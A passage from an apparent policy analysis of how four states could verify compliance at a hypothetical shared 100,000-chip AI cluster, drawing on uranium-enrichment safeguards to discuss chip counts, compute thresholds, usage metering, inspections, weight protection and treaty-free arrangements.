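The supplier is the main other candidate to make the declarations, because it knows what it sold and has less reason to hide a missing chip. But it doesn't know what is at the site today. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that American export records show cumulative shipments, not current stocks. The United States already requires some approved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

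The supplier's figures would be more useful as a check on the operator's. If the supplier had shipped 104,000 chips, and the operator had 100,000 in use, 3,000 in store and receipts for 900 returned to the factory, the gap would be:

104,000 − 100,000 − 3,000 − 900 = 100 chips

The operator would have to explain the missing 100, just as uranium shippers and receivers have to explain a difference in their weights.

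#### Workload declarations

The tenant should declare the workload because it chooses what to run and may encrypt the data so that the operator cannot read it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists what an IAEA-like body for computing could certify: the total computing used in training, the type and size of the model, whether the developer had completed safety tests, and any limits on where and how people may use the model. An operator could measure the total computing but would have to ask the tenant for the rest.

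A tenant can also divide one training project among several clusters. If it rented 25,000 chips at each of four sites, each operator would see only a quarter of the chips, and only the tenant could declare the whole project.

These duties could instead fall on the operator, which the host state can compel more easily. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes requiring a licence for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, the capacity of about 100 of the chips in this example. Licensees would have to track hardware and check their customers' identities. The United States briefly had a reporting rule for cloud providers with clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The invented cluster has exactly that capacity, so its operator could have stayed below the threshold by removing one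 chip. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025.

The tenant is abroad, so if it keeps the duty to declare, the host state could require it to name a representative in the country who is legally responsible for the declarations. The operator would not release chips for a large run until the inspectorate had acknowledged the tenant's declaration, and would send the inspectorate its own record of the hours used. The inspectorate would use this record to check the tenant's declaration and would not treat it as a second one.

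#### Site access

The host state's authority should receive requests for access, get the inspectors into the building and report any delay. A company can let inspectors in, but it cannot issue visas or order the police to help if someone blocks an inspection. The two-hour limit comes from the rule for unannounced visits to centrifuge halls, and inspectors based abroad would need visas in advance for the limit to have any effect.

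The operator could let inspectors in more quickly because it wouldn't have to wait for officials. It also has a commercial reason to cooperate, since it could lose future chips if it refused. The host state has a conflict of interest because its fund owns 40% of the company. To reduce this conflict, the inspectorate would tell all four governments about every late or refused visit, and the supplier state could then stop deliveries.

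The supplier state could also make visits by its own officials a condition of its export licences. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that American officials share such work with exporters and accredited private auditors, partly because the export-control agency has too few resources to do it all. Inspectors need the host's permission to enter its territory, whoever sends them.

#### Protection of secrets

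The operator should report suspected leaks because it controls the doors and the network connections. It would notify all four governments directly, so that no single authority could delay the news as the Dutch did in the Khan affair.

The tenant could plausibly do the reporting instead of the operator. It owns the model weights, knows best what they are worth, and might notice a theft from its own offices that the operator could not. But it would not see leaks involving the chips' design or the owners' equipment, and it would have much the same reason as the operator to keep an embarrassing theft quiet.

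Inspections could expose secrets, so the operator would agree in advance on what inspectors may see. Belfield suggests that inspectors check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. They would then not need to read the tenant's code or copy its weights.

#### Changed ownership and withdrawal

The foreign cloud firm should report changes of ownership because control of the cluster changes if the firm sells its 60% stake or is itself bought. The operator might first learn of a takeover of its parent from news reports. One reason to assign the reporting to the operator is that it is in the host state and already files with the company register there, but a register usually records a sale after it has happened.

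Three months' notice would give the other governments time to object. Narvik went from joint ownership to a single owner in less than six months, so an annual report would have been too slow. The firm would also be a good source of warning if the host state seized the cluster, because the firm would lose its property.

A notice of withdrawal should list the chips still at the site and any copies of models kept there. The duties to protect secrets and accept inspections would continue after a partner left, as they do under the Treaty of Almelo. Avellar and Grunewald explain that American export law still applies to chips from the United States after a foreign company resells them, so some duties already follow the chips.

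### How quickly a tenant could break the rules

Suppose the four states require approval for any training run above 10²⁶ operations, a threshold Belfield described in 2024 as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that the cluster achieves 40% of its full speed:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

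10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The cluster would reach the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 2.9 days. A tenant that hid the work on a tenth of the cluster would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶. With chips five times as fast, the full cluster would reach 10²⁶ in under six days.

Twice-yearly reports, like those the United States requires from approved data centres, would therefore be far too infrequent, because the tenant could complete six such runs between reports. The formula for random visits to centrifuge halls also gives the chance that inspectors would arrive during a run.

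| Random visits a year | Chance of a visit during a 29-day run | Chance of a visit during a 2.9-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 3% |
| 12 | 63% | 9% |
| 37 | 95% | 26% |

Even 37 visits might not be enough, because racks of working chips look much the same to an inspector whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The tenant could also save its training progress, switch to permitted work during the visit, and resume afterward.

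Continuous records are more promising than frequent visits. The forbidden run needs:

100,000 chips × 24 hours × 28.9 days = about 69 million chip-hours

Ansari describes a proposal for cloud providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. At this cluster, a warning at 35 million chip-hours would come after about two weeks. Weekly totals would reveal the run after it had used about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the limit. A weekly report would come too late for the EU threshold, so the operator would have to report daily.

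With such records, inspectors would no longer have to arrive at the right moment. They would mainly check that the meters were genuine and that nobody had bypassed them. A dozen unannounced visits a year might be enough, provided any tampering left clear signs on the equipment.

The 29-day figure is a planning aid, much like the IAEA's significant quantity. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that even one old nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while AI becomes gradually more useful as its performance improves. Falling below the computing threshold does not make a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations harmless. A tenant can also get around such a threshold by improving an existing model with a much shorter run or by training a small model to imitate a larger one, and Ansari lists both methods.

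### Where the comparison with enrichment fails

Several proposed remedies are ready to use, but some of the most important are still only ideas. The readiness ratings in the table come from Ansari, except the one for accredited auditors.

| Difference from an enrichment plant | Proposed remedy | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can count chips, but owners can move or imitate them | Physical inspection | Available now |
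| | Chip registry, and location checks by signal delay | Near-term |
| Computation leaves no material balance | Cloud providers' usage records | Available now |
| | Tamper-resistant counters on chips, and proof of training | Needs research and development |
| Thieves can copy weights | Secure processing areas on chips | Needs research and development |
| Tenants work remotely | Identity checks on customers | Near-term |
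| | Cryptographic approval of runs by several parties | Speculative |
| No treaty or inspectorate exists | Conditions in export licences | Available now |
| | Accredited auditors | No accreditation system yet |

#### Counting the chips

Counting is the closest match to nuclear accounting, because each chip is a separate object that can have its own number. If 1% of the 100,000 chips were missing or fake, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one:

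1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95

Inspectors need to test the sampled machines as well as read their labels, and to check the identity of the people who show them around. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 American indictment of three men accused of conspiring to smuggle servers to China. The men allegedly put manufacturers' labels and serial numbers on dummy servers to fool inspectors, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

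Signal delay provides a way to check a chip's location between visits. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer proves that the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up several dozen such servers and running them for several years would cost less than $1 million.

None of these measures would reveal an undeclared cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. In a separate effort covering only large sites, it had identified the facilities housing about 15% of the total. Satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, so a cluster like this one would be hard to hide. A tenant could more easily hide a few thousand extra chips in an ordinary building, much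 as a state could hide a centrifuge plant.

#### Accounting for computation

An operator can draw up a balance for chip-hours, like the one for uranium, but it proves much less. In a 30-day month the cluster has:

100,000 × 24 × 30 = 72 million chip-hours

Suppose the operator records 42 million for training, 25 million for serving customers and 5 million idle. The total would still be correct if the tenant had labelled forbidden training as serving customers. Undeclared enrichment at reactor grade creates the same difficulty, but it needs feed pipes and cylinders that inspectors can find, whereas a change of software doesn't physically change the building.

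Power meters can at least expose a false claim that the chips were idle, because working chips draw much more electricity. According to Ansari, software that looks for patterns in power, network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody has systematically tested it against a tenant trying to deceive it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that users may disguise forbidden work as permitted work.

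A stronger method is to repeat some of the training. The tenant regularly saves the weights and records which data it used. Inspectors then rerun a short stretch of their choosing on a cluster that both sides trust and check whether they get the same result. This could show that the declared training took place, but not that nothing else did, so the inspectors would also have to account for the remaining chip-hours. Methods for doing this securely and efficiently still need work.

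Tamper-resistant counters on the chips could record every operation. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to come into use. The 100,000 chips already in the cluster might never have them. Sensors and network equipment outside the chips could be ready sooner, and would suit a cluster whose chips come from a state the host does not fully trust.

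#### Keeping weights in one place

Copying weights leaves the original untouched, as copying Urenco's drawings did. Weights are also very quick to move. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes:

16 trillion bits ÷ 100 billion bits a second = 160 seconds

Over a connection limited to 10 million bits a second, the same transfer would take more than 18 days, which would give the operator time to notice. But a tenant serving millions of customers needs a faster connection, and may have a legitimate reason to move its model to another site.

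*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a cluster, building on earlier work on a "digital perimeter" around the machines. Inspectors could later compare data the tenant showed them with the fingerprints to find out whether the tenant had altered it. The method is meant to work without any processor that both sides must trust, which would be useful to four governments with different suppliers. It is still at the research stage, and while fingerprints would help show that data had left the cluster, they could not bring it back.

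Secure processing areas on chips would protect weights while a model was running. According to Ansari, the versions on AI chips do not yet support work spread across many chips, which training a large model requires. Even perfect protection at the cluster would not cover a copy that the tenant had already taken home, so the tenant's duties would have to apply to every copy, and its own government would have to enforce them.

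#### Reaching a tenant abroad

Inspectors at an enrichment plant can question the people who run it, because they work on site. At the hypothetical cluster, the host state's inspectors might meet only electricians and repair staff, while the engineers who choose the workload are in another country.

The simplest remedy is an identity check, in which the operator would establish who owned the tenant, who would use the chips and why. These checks can catch a front company, but a genuine customer can also break the rules, and a rejected customer can try another operator. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest auditing how much computing a cloud provider supplies to each customer. They call this method new and rate its likely effectiveness as medium.

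*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines technical checks with measures that rely on staff, including whistleblower programmes. At this cluster, a whistleblower would probably work for the tenant and need protection under the law of the tenant's state. The tenant's government would therefore have to join the agreement, even though it has no shares or chips in the project.

Several parties could also control the cluster directly. In one design, the chips would not begin a large run until each party had approved it with its own cryptographic key. The cloud firm, the fund and the supplier state would each have a veto similar to those on Urenco's Joint Committee, except that the machines would enforce it. Ansari found no prototype, and nobody has settled what should happen if one party fails to reply. A government could also withhold its key to hold up an ordinary project for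 political reasons.

#### Working without a treaty

The joint inspectorate in this example does not exist, and no treaty requires the four states to create one. Belfield expects an international agency to develop over years or decades. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its model agreement for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty came only in the early 1970s.

In the meantime, the parties could put most of the duties into documents they already need. The supplier state's export licence could require chip counts and visits. The host state's permits could require the operator to admit inspectors, and the tenant's lease could require workload declarations. An accredited auditor could receive the reports, but Avellar and Grunewald note that no accreditation system exists for auditors of chip exports.

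These documents would not give the four states equal standing. The supplier state could change its licence terms without asking the others, as the United States has done, and the tenant's state would have no document of its own. The lease and permits would also offer little protection against the host state. If it seized the cluster, its own courts would probably decide whether the owners could have it back.

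If the host seized 100,000 chips, the supplier state could respond by withholding new ones. Belfield thinks this would be effective because advanced chips go out of date within years or even months. But the host would still have the seized chips, which could complete twelve runs of 10²⁶ operations in the first year alone.
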